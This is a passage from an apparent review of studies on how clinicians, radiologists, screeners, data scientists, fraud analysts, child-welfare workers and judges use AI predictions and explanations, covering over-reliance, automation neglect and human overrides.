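| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard AI with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased AI with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. If these averages held for any mix of cases, a tool without heat maps would lower accuracy overall once more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased in this way.

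Heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost, and this improvement could be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heat maps may have slightly increased the loss or reversed more than half of it.

The clinicians had two ways to catch the error. Malcom and Smith say the AI based its diagnosis on the X-ray. The clinicians also had the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, and with that information and no AI, they were right 73% of the time. The heat maps also revealed the bias by marking irrelevant parts of the image, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80.

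LIME had revealed a similar fault in the program that sorted messages about Christianity and atheism, but anyone could see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The heat map was harder to interpret, because a clinician had to notice that the marks lay on bone instead of lung, realise that bone density was a proxy for age, and conclude that the AI was treating old age as pneumonia. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. If so many clinicians missed a fault that the explanation displayed, it seems unlikely that they would use an explanation to discover a missing variable.

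### Choosing an antidepressant

Heat maps are hard to read, so clinicians might do better with explanations in words. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021) with 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug in 17 scenarios, based on five invented patients whose names and ages changed each time. Five scenarios came without advice. In the other 12, a simulated AI listed five drugs and highlighted the top one, which was a good choice in two thirds of cases and a poor one in the rest.

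Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). A clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose. One of the AI's wrong recommendations put venlafaxine first for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although under published guidelines it is a less preferred option for such patients. The vignette mentioned the heart disease, so clinicians had the information they needed to reject the advice.

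Each recommendation came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The placebo explanation was only a statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature-based explanation highlighted four aspects of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. A heuristic-based explanation gave relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

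| Explanation | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357. Wrong advice lowered their score to 0.299 on average, while right advice raised it only to 0.384, a rise that could be due to chance. Across all the scenarios with advice, they scored 0.356, almost the same as without it.

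Clinicians scored significantly lower when they received wrong advice with a feature-based explanation (0.262) than when they received no advice. Jacobs and colleagues infer that such explanations can make over-reliance worse. But this comparison combines the effect of the wrong advice with that of the explanation. Isolating the explanation's effect requires comparing 0.262 with 0.298, the score for wrong advice without any explanation. The 95% intervals overlap widely (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345), so the difference may well be chance. The experiment gives better evidence that feature-based explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice than that they did additional harm.

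Clinicians also made little use of good advice. The simulated AI would have scored 0.667 alone, so they could have nearly doubled their score by always accepting its top choice. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were extremely familiar with it. Clinicians with greater familiarity were also less accurate and more confident, and they rated the AI as more useful. Clinicians may have followed the advice so rarely partly because the researchers presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, so they could not learn how far to trust any of them.

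### An explanation can make a narrow model look complete

In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter about this experiment, McCradden (2021) suggests why a list of patient features might be especially persuasive. The simulated AI predicted whether a patient would stay on a drug or stop taking it. A doctor also has to consider side effects, other illnesses, the danger of an overdose, and what the patient wants and can afford. Doctors make such judgements by combining medical evidence with facts about the individual. An explanation that lists four such facts looks like the same kind of reasoning, so the doctor may believe that the model has weighed everything, when it has predicted only one outcome.

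This is the same problem as the missing damp, except that it concerns what the model predicts as well as which inputs it uses. A model might use every relevant fact about a patient to predict whether they will stop taking a drug, without assessing whether the drug is worth its side effects. The idea is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because nobody asked the clinicians what they thought the AI had taken into account.

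McCradden also objects to scoring treatment choices as right or wrong. If a clinician prescribes a cheaper drug because the patient can't afford the best one, it would be odd to call that a mistake. The objection is weaker for this experiment, since the invented patients had no stated budget or preferences. It matters more in hospitals, where a doctor who departs from the AI's advice for a good reason would appear in the records as having failed to follow accurate advice.

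McCradden proposes telling clinicians clearly which single consideration the model covers and keeping it separate from the others. McCradden sees a hint that this could work in how the clinicians who knew most about machine learning responded. They relied on the advice least but rated it most useful, perhaps because they treated it as one consideration among several. However, they also chose worse drugs by the specialists' standard, which is hard to reconcile with using the advice wisely.

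### Does the content of an explanation matter?

The placebo explanation was meant to separate the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of its content. Two more recent studies approach the same problem with real explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes the first in a review of clinical imaging research. In this experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heat map. The heat maps came from SmoothGrad, a method that finds the pixels where a small change would alter the prediction most and averages the result over many copies of the scan with random noise added.

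Accuracy rose significantly, from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions. Adding the heat map brought accuracy to 88.5%, which was not significantly higher than with predictions alone. If every surgeon read every scan, each condition had 875 readings, and the difference between 87.7% and 88.5% is about seven correct readings.

The order of the conditions makes it hard to interpret the first gain, because surgeons who look at a scan a second time may notice something new even without AI. Overall accuracy can't show why the second gain was small. The surgeons may have ignored the heat maps, or the heat maps may have made them accept more right predictions and more wrong ones, as highlighted words did in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

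The second study addresses this by changing the explanation but not the advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes an AI that recommends insulin doses and lists how much each feature of the patient contributed to the dose. Doctors first chose a dose alone, then with the AI's dose, and then with the AI's dose and its explanation. In ten cases the researchers replaced the real explanation with a faulty one. They shuffled the features and contributions so that each contribution was listed beside the wrong feature. Experts checked that none of the results described a rare but plausible patient. The doctors did not know the explanations were faulty.

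A test like this can show whether doctors read an explanation or are merely reassured by having one. If a shuffled explanation helps as much as a real one, the real one's content can't be the cause of the improvement. If doctors do worse with the shuffled version, they must be paying attention to its content, though they may also believe it. The study presents the ten cases as an exploration, and they are too few to cover the variety of patients a dosing tool would have to handle.

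The researchers scored the AI's effect by combining the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence in it, but the two can change independently. Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians made worse choices after wrong advice but were just as confident as after right advice or none. A shuffled explanation also tests only how doctors read the features in the model. If the model had no record of meals, neither the shuffled explanation nor the correct one would show a missed meal.

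### Two readers of the same X-ray

None of these experiments varied how much the professionals knew that the AI did not. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 227 radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals. They judged chest X-rays of past patients under four conditions:

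| | Without clinical history | With clinical history |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| **With AI** | X-ray and AI prediction | X-ray, history and AI prediction |

The clinical history consisted of the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. It can change how a radiologist interprets an image. For example, a white patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is most likely if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

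The AI was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and used only the image, so the radiologist alone had access to the clinical history. The AI gave the radiologist a probability for each condition, but no heat map or other feature-importance explanation. The experiment therefore tests how experts combine two sources of information, but it cannot show whether an explanation would help them.

To judge accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest specialists, each with at least ten years' experience, to assess every patient from the X-ray and the history. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. The specialists may sometimes be wrong, but many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the available tests only for patients who already look ill. The researchers measured how far each radiologist's probability was from the specialists'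 verdict. A radiologist who gives 30% for a condition that the specialists consider absent is 30 points off. On average, the radiologists were 22 points off.

Clinical history reduced this distance by 4%, or a little less than one point. The AI's predictions did not reduce it significantly, although radiologists who saw them moved their assessments closer to the AI's. This is surprising because the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own assessment would have been better still. The combination scored 0.88 and the AI alone scored 0.85 on the pneumonia researchers' scale, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

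Gains and losses roughly cancel out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate probability. The AI also improved accuracy when radiologists were unsure on their own, but reduced it when they were already confident, and usually right, that the condition was absent.

### Under-use and error at once

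Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{final}}}{1-p_{\text{final}}}=d\,\log\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{1-p_{\text{own}}}+b\,\log L$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is the radiologist's probability without AI and $p_{\text{final}}$ is the probability with it. The AI's evidence, $L$, is how many times more often the AI gives such a prediction for patients with the condition than for patients without it. The weights $d$ and $b$ show how much the radiologist relies on each source. Someone who uses all the information correctly calculates $L$ correctly and has a weight of 1 for both sources.

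Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without AI. They found $d=0.88$ and $b=0.26$, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight. They call this *automation neglect*. It did not come from a low opinion of the tool, since only 16% of participants in a closing survey thought it was inaccurate.

The other mistake concerns $L$. The radiologist and the AI look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist's own estimate already reflects part of what the AI has found. In the best-fitting model, radiologists ignore this overlap and treat the AI's assessment as independent evidence. Agarwal and colleagues call this *signal dependence neglect*, and it includes the correlation neglect that can mislead a demand manager.

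An invented example shows how the two mistakes interact. Suppose that 20% of patients have a condition and that a faint shadow leads a radiologist to estimate a 30% chance that a particular patient has it.

| | AI gives 40% | AI gives 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ if the overlap is ignored | 2.67 | 0.21 |
| Radiologist's final probability, with the estimated weights | 38% | 24% |
| Final probability with full weights, if the AI's evidence were all new | 53% | 8% |

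Suppose the AI usually gives about 50% to X-rays with a shadow like this one. In the first column, its 40% is then mildly reassuring, and the radiologist should go below 30%. But 40% is above the average of 20%, so it looks like evidence for the condition, and the radiologist goes up to 38%. In the second column, the AI gives only 5% despite the shadow, which is very reassuring. The radiologist moves in the right direction but stops at 24%, which is far too high.

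Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would improve the second answer but worsen the first, raising it from 38% towards 53%. Naive advice weighting has the same drawback. In the researchers' model, a person whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight can't be worse off for seeing it, because they still move part of the way towards the right answer. Explaining the harm therefore requires the second mistake as well.

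The data support this account fairly well. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own probability on average, although combining the information correctly would have lowered it. Agarwal and colleagues also divided the cases by whether ignoring the overlap should help or mislead radiologists. AI predictions brought radiologists 9.5 points closer to the panel in cases where ignoring the overlap should still move them in the right direction without going too far, but took them 4.2 points further away where it should move them in the wrong direction.

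Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a very low probability of a problem, so fear of lawsuits over missed diagnoses can't fully explain their behavior. That fear would lead them to raise their estimates when the AI gave a high probability, but never to lower them. The researchers registered the main experiment in advance but not this part of the analysis, which makes it weaker evidence. They considered several versions of the model and chose the one that fitted best.

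### Why disclosure was not enough

All the radiologists had learned that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had to pass a comprehension test before starting. This is feature disclosure, which had helped the demand forecasters. There was no comparison group without this information, so we don't know how much it helped the radiologists, but they evidently still made large mistakes.

The likely reason is that a radiologist can't divide the work as neatly as a demand manager can. A radiologist could leave the X-ray to the AI and adjust only for the patient's history, but would then discard their own reading of the image, which may contain something the AI missed. To use both readings, they need to know how much the two overlap. It is easy to remember that the AI has not seen the history, but that doesn't help them judge the overlap.

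Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should usually assign a case to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment better. The hospital would use the AI's prediction to decide which of the two gets the case. They calculate that few cases should go to a radiologist who also sees the AI's prediction.

This may be the most accurate arrangement on average, but it removes the person who could account for variables the AI lacks. If the AI is confident that an X-ray is normal and the hospital files it without a human reader, nobody compares the image with the patient's history, even when the history would have changed the diagnosis, as the broken leg changes the prediction in Meehl's example. The calculated average includes such cases, but the AI cannot identify them because it does not have the history.

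Greater expertise did not clearly help, either. On average, 48% of the radiologists improved with AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis of their data by Yu and colleagues, who found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit. They also cite Martin, who found larger gains among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy, probably because they could better tell when they needed advice.

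### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

Diagnosis is unusual in that specialists can agree on a standard for many cases. Professionals also have to judge ideas whose value nobody knows yet. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 228 people who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 proposals. They made some decisions without AI, some with only an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale.

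*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier draft by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes the set-up in detail. The proposals were real entries to a 2024 competition on fair access to health care run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. Screeners decided whether each entry met a minimum standard for the next round. The AI was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, so its rationales are less sophisticated than those of current systems.

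Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision that it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Adding rationales led people to follow the AI more often but did not further improve their decisions. Lane and colleagues found that rationales had more influence when they were persuasive or when they were consistent across the criteria. Screeners apparently treated a coherent rationale as a sign of a sound recommendation.

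This resembles the effect of highlighted words in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, but "quality" is harder to define here because no laboratory test can establish whether an early proposal deserved to go through. The abstract that reports the improvement doesn't include the standard used to measure it. If the standard came from experienced judges, a better decision is one closer to theirs. That could penalise unusual ideas, which experienced judges may also undervalue. Lane and colleagues report tentative evidence that rationales led screeners to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. Such proposals are likely to have merits that the usual criteria leave out, and these merits will be missing from a fluent argument based on those criteria.

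The earlier draft has the most direct comparison of experts and non-experts in this group of studies. It classed 72 of the screeners as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, while the other 156 came from the wider community. The AI influenced both groups in much the same way. However, the experts were people familiar with the competition, who did not necessarily know about health care.

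The same draft reports that rationales made no difference when the AI rejected a proposal on objective grounds, which screeners could check against the facts. When it rejected one on subjective grounds, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort would predict something similar, since nobody can quickly check an opinion about how promising an idea is. Screeners who clicked more often when considering an objective rejection were also more likely to overrule it. Looking more closely may have made them doubt the AI, or they may have looked more closely because they already doubted it.

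### Real stakes, time pressure and the chance to examine the patient

In most of these experiments, nobody's health depended on the answer. The antidepressant study paid clinicians a $20 gift card for 17 decisions about hypothetical patients, which may have contributed to their low scores. The radiologists also knew that their cases were in the past. But they were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed the same patients, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, so low effort is a poor explanation for their mistakes. An experiment can also imitate remote X-ray reading well, since that work is done on a screen.

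Time pressure is harder to reproduce in an experiment. The radiologists had no time limit and spent just under three minutes on each patient, and AI predictions made them about 4% slower. A hospital that buys such a tool may give each radiologist more patients because it expects the tool to save time. The radiologists would then have less time to compare the prediction with the patient's history, so over-reliance could be more common than in the experiment.

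The experiments also contained far more bad advice than would be acceptable in a hospital. A third of the antidepressant recommendations were wrong, and half of the AI predictions in the respiratory study came from biased models. If the effort account is right, checking is less worthwhile when errors are rare, so clinicians who use a tool that is nearly always right may check it less carefully than the participants did and miss a larger share of its errors.

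For missing variables, the most important difference between a vignette and real practice is that a vignette supplies facts someone else has already collected. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment read the results of a physical examination they hadn't done themselves. They couldn't listen to the patient's chest again, ask when the cough began or order another test. A vignette therefore can't show whether a prediction makes people stop searching for more information.

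Some researchers have tried to make physicians search for information themselves. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, physicians entered a simulated intensive-care room and assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They reviewed the records and examined a mannequin, and then an experimenter playing the nurse asked what fluids and blood-pressure drugs to give in the next hour. Eye tracking can record whether a physician looks at the patient or only at the screen. But a mannequin has only the signs its designers gave it, while on a real ward a physician may find something that neither the AI's developers nor an experiment's designers had thought to include.

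## Observation and surveys of people using these systems at work

Data scientists probably look at feature-importance charts more often than any other professionals, because they use them to check a model before anyone else relies on it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how well data scientists do this check. They first asked six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They then built those problems into an exercise and watched 11 people with machine-learning experience try to find them.

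### Faults planted in an income model

The exercise used American census data from 1994 and models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants worked with a *generalised additive model*, or GAM, a readable model that adds up one curve for each feature. The other five used SHAP charts of a more complex model. Everyone had a printed tutorial, could explore the data freely and answered questions about each problem. The researchers used a generous standard, counting a problem as noticed if the answer showed any confusion or suspicion, or asked for more tests.

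| Problem | How it appeared in the exercise | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled-in missing values | A tenth of the high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |
| Redundant features | Two features both recorded education | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours came in four arbitrary groups | 3 |
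| Data that change over time | A question asked whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| Too few cases for debugging | A question asked how to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

Only the first four were faults in the data, and participants spotted them 11 times out of a possible 44. They did much better on the last two, which were questions about the limits of the model and the charts. Participants could know without a chart that jobs have changed since 1994, and the question strongly hinted at the answer. People may well be able to think about what lies outside a model's data when asked.

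The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the charts. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data and was satisfied when the result agreed with SHAP about age. But the test used the same faulty data that the model had learned from, so the agreement didn't show that the pattern was real.

Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Two instead made little use of them. One of the two couldn't work out how SHAP calculated its scores and began to doubt that it was an explanation tool.

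### What data scientists took the charts to mean

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important, much like the shuffled explanations in the insulin study. People who saw the false charts had less confidence in the model, so they paid some attention to the content. But they found the explanations just as reasonable as the other group did, and rated the model just as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably, and few mentioned suspicions.

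Most participants could not say what the charts showed. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% did so for the charts of the whole model. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers. In the house-price example, this would be like reading the £35,000 bar for floor area as a house price. Some participants expected the tools to check automatically for social bias, which the tools cannot do.

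One comment shows how a missing variable can make a chart more convincing. A participant who had seen the real charts noticed that the model gave widowed people a better chance of a high income, and thought this was correct "since they are more likely to inherit assets". The census data had no column for inheritance. The participant had thought of a variable the model left out, as designers hope experts will, but used it to justify the chart instead of questioning it.

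Participants with more machine-learning experience were less willing to put the model into use, which is encouraging, but the relationship was weak. Kaur and colleagues describe a strong negative correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations, yet it was −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. People also read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts. Another team should repeat this comparison, because the two tools explained different models and Caruana, who used GAMs on the pneumonia data, is one of the study's authors.

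The survey shows that people who build models for a living can misread these charts while feeling sure that they understand them. It had no group without charts, so it can't show that charts made people more willing to accept the model. None of the planted faults involved a variable that the model lacked.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study exactly. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports a related study, in which ten practitioners used a different explanation tool. Most used it successfully to answer questions, although they struggled with background concepts such as how common each outcome was to begin with. The paper recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced practitioners. Kaur and colleagues had also given their participants tutorials, so the quality of the tutorial evidently matters.

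### Clear charts and confident analysts

Fraud analysts use SHAP charts for individual decisions, often under time pressure. For *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from a real fraud data set and four public ones on credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw a model's risk score, usually with a bar chart and a few reasons in words. They then decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

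The study compared eight versions of the Shapley calculation, which differ in how they handle features that the calculation has not yet included. For example, to calculate the expected price of a house from its floor area alone, a program has to fill in a value for the year of construction. It can use zero, the average year, the years of randomly chosen houses, or the years of similar houses. Each choice can produce different bars for the same prediction.

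The table gives results for four of the versions as *odds ratios*, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for confidence and accuracy compare each version with seeing no chart, and those for clarity compare it with the average chart.

| What the program fills in | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| The average value | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Each value drawn separately from all cases | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
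| Values from similar cases | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write in their abstract that explanations "consistently" raised confidence, but in their results they single out three versions, including the second and fourth in the table. The odds of reporting higher confidence were 58% greater with the fourth version than without a chart, while accuracy stayed the same.

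A company that asked its analysts which chart was clearest would choose the third version, and one that asked how sure they felt would choose the fourth, but neither question measures which chart leads to better decisions. Surveys that ask clinicians what kind of explanation they prefer have the same limit. Clinicians can judge whether an explanation is easy to read and resembles their own reasoning, but an explanation can have both qualities even when the model ignores an important symptom. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Preferences still affect whether people will use a tool at all, so designers have reason to collect them, along with a separate measure of decisions.

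Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that the higher confidence carries a risk of automation bias. This is sensible, but accuracy alone can't confirm it, as the experiments with highlighted words showed. The professional analysts were no more accurate than the other participants. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company with no obvious interest in finding that such charts don't help.

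### What a hotline worker hears

Child-protection hotline workers hear things from callers that are never entered in a database, whereas fraud analysts and data scientists mostly look at the same data as the model. The best-studied tool used on such hotlines is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016.

The tool uses administrative records about everyone connected with a call, including earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and mental-health services. One model estimates the chance that authorities will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the chance that somebody will report the child again. The tool converts these probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any child in the case, without giving reasons for it. If the placement score is 18 or more, a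 worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

The tool was meant to help when a call is vague or inconclusive. Workers can see the same records, but each case has hundreds of items, too many for anyone to weigh systematically during a shift.

### When the score was wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some scores. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool might have counted no earlier reports for a family that had several. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used these errors to study whether workers noticed them in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls between 2015 and 2017.

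Workers used the tool. The overall share of calls that led to an investigation stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards for families whose correct placement score was 18 or more. But workers also departed from wrong scores. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate families with a correct placement score of 18 or more, however low the score on the screen was.

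Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers clearly corrected these errors only in the highest range. Of the cases that the tool wrongly marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, workers sent 57% for investigation, compared with 66% of all cases with that mark. A worker who fears missing an abused child may see an unnecessary investigation as the safer mistake, although it burdens the family.

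De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what investigators did, because a correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, investigators opened a child-welfare case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, but for only 15% of the others. This suggests that the workers' corrections were good. But the comparison covers only families that workers chose to investigate, so it leaves out any calls they wrongly dismissed.

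The errors also differ from the house-price example, where the model left out damp. Here the tool was built to use the information, but the glitch had turned it into zeros, and workers could look up the right figures. They may have noticed a bad score because the records contradicted it, because the call sounded alarming, or both. The study is therefore good evidence that workers can catch wrong inputs, but weaker evidence that they can make up for variables the model lacks.

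The study also can't show what effect a feature-importance explanation would have had. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have exposed the glitch, since a worker would have seen "earlier reports: 0" beside a thick file, or that workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the file. Nobody has tested which is more likely with these workers, but the experiments with doctors give some reason to worry that they would trust the list.

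### Why workers overrode the score

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the same agency. Most said they decided whether to follow the score based mainly on the details of the allegation and the family's situation. In one case, the score seemed high because the records included the child's father, but the worker knew that he was in prison and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, and the tool had no information about the visit.

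Workers also considered why someone was calling. Repeated reports can raise the score even when they come from separated parents who keep reporting each other. A worker who hears the dispute on the phone can discount those reports. A complete list of the model's inputs would show that it uses repeated reports, but would not include what the worker knows about the reason for them.

These accounts help explain the overrides in the earlier study, but they don't prove that the overrides were right. Parents in a bitter dispute may still be telling the truth about each other. Kawakami and colleagues observed 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. Their findings describe how workers reasoned rather than what later happened to the children.

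Even after years with the tool, most workers knew little about how it worked or what data it used. One asked the interviewer which features went into the score. The county published documentation on the web but deliberately gave its workers little information, because it feared they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. In the laboratory, by contrast, disclosing the features helped the demand forecasters.

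The workers investigated the tool themselves by trying to guess scores in advance. One said colleagues would "gamble on what this score's gonna be". Some also calculated the score with and without a particular family member to see how much that person's records mattered. This comparison is a small-scale version of the testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The workers became fairly good at predicting scores, but some scores still surprised them.

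Since 2018 the tool has also used the broad type of allegation, such as neglect or a caregiver's substance abuse. Workers had asked for this, but it makes it harder for them to tell which of their information the tool already uses. A worker who doesn't know about the change might raise the assessed risk because the caller mentioned drugs, when the score already reflects that. Even workers who know about it have to judge how much of the caller's story the category captures.

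The interviews, summarised in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), also showed that workers focused on whether a child would be in danger soon, while the tool predicted events much further ahead. A worker can therefore accept a score as accurate and still close the case.

In a series of classroom studies that Holstein and colleagues summarise, teachers also checked live AI recommendations about their students against what they could see and hear, such as a student's body language or description of a problem. This often led them to reinterpret a recommendation or decide it was irrelevant. Checking is far easier for a teacher, who can walk over to the student, than for a hotline worker with one phone call.

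### Did the workers make screening fairer?

Two findings about race from Allegheny County seem to conflict. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a research group's summary of its own study, credits workers with reducing racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. One worker it quotes thought that a prison term ten years ago was irrelevant to the present situation. Rittenhouse (2026) finds that the tool itself reduced disparities between Black and white children in decisions to investigate and in removals from home.

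The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. GroupLens compares the workers' decisions with what the tool alone would have recommended, and Rittenhouse compares decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it. If both are right, workers and tool together produced smaller disparities than either would have alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who looked only at the first year and a half, found no significant change in disparities, so the size of the effect may depend on the period and the method.

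### Overrides that make decisions worse

The same freedom to override has had worse results in American courts, where judges use risk scores to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' review of this research, supporters expected the scores to produce a large and lasting fall in detention. Some studies found no effect and others found a much smaller fall, largely because judges differed widely in how far they followed the scores.

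Overrides can also create unfairness that was not in the scores. The review describes Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the gap in detention between Black and white defendants widened after the scores were introduced. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black. Suppose a tool gives 100 white and 100 Black defendants the same low-risk score, and judges still detain 10% of the white defendants and 20% of the Black defendants.

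Judges sometimes learn facts in the courtroom that the score leaves out. Researchers can check whether a judge was right to depart from the score only when the judge releases someone with a high score. If the judge detains someone with a low score, researchers can't observe what that person would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem.

People may also correct errors in only one direction, so the fact that they catch some mistakes is little evidence that they catch the opposite kind. When clerical mistakes in Maryland produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences but discounted those that were too harsh. Hotline workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

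Averages can also hide large differences between decision-makers. Two judges may override the score equally often, one because of relevant facts about the defendant and the other because of an irrelevant impression. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, cite a bail study by Angelova and colleagues both as a reason to worry about overrides and as evidence that experts can partly correct an algorithm by using context. Both uses make sense if only some judges have useful private information and use it well. In that case, abolishing overrides would remove good judgments as well as bad ones, and praising overrides in general would encourage both.

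Businesses face the same problem when managers override an algorithm's orders or prices, and the editorial in *Management Science* noted that such overrides often make predictions worse. But a shop can test its overrides more easily than a court can. It could apply a random half of its managers' proposed changes, keep the algorithm's orders for the other half, and compare the profits. A single average for the whole shop might hide differences between products, since a manager who knows about a local festival has a better reason to order more drinks than to change the order for light bulbs.

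### A randomised trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills also ran the strongest field test of whether people can combine a score with their own information. It took place at another American child-protection agency, where teams of about five social workers discuss most reports the morning after they arrive. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. The trial had a sample of 4,681. Teams did not have to consult or follow the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

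The study measured harm mainly through hospital records. This avoids the gap in most of the other studies, because hospitals record a child's injury whether or not anyone investigated the family. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer injury-related hospital admissions. The teams investigated the same overall share of families, but their investigations shifted towards children who were more likely to come to harm.

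The teams didn't achieve this by investigating more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the teams considered which children would benefit from an investigation, who aren't always the ones at high risk. If social workers already visit a family every week, another investigation may add little, even when the score is 20.

Judging by their notes, teams with access to the score appear to have paid more attention to information that complemented it, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since earlier reports. This may be how the score helped. The gains were concentrated in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers some effort in searching a family's history, leaving more time for the new allegation. If so, the workers were following something close to the divide-and-conquer rule.

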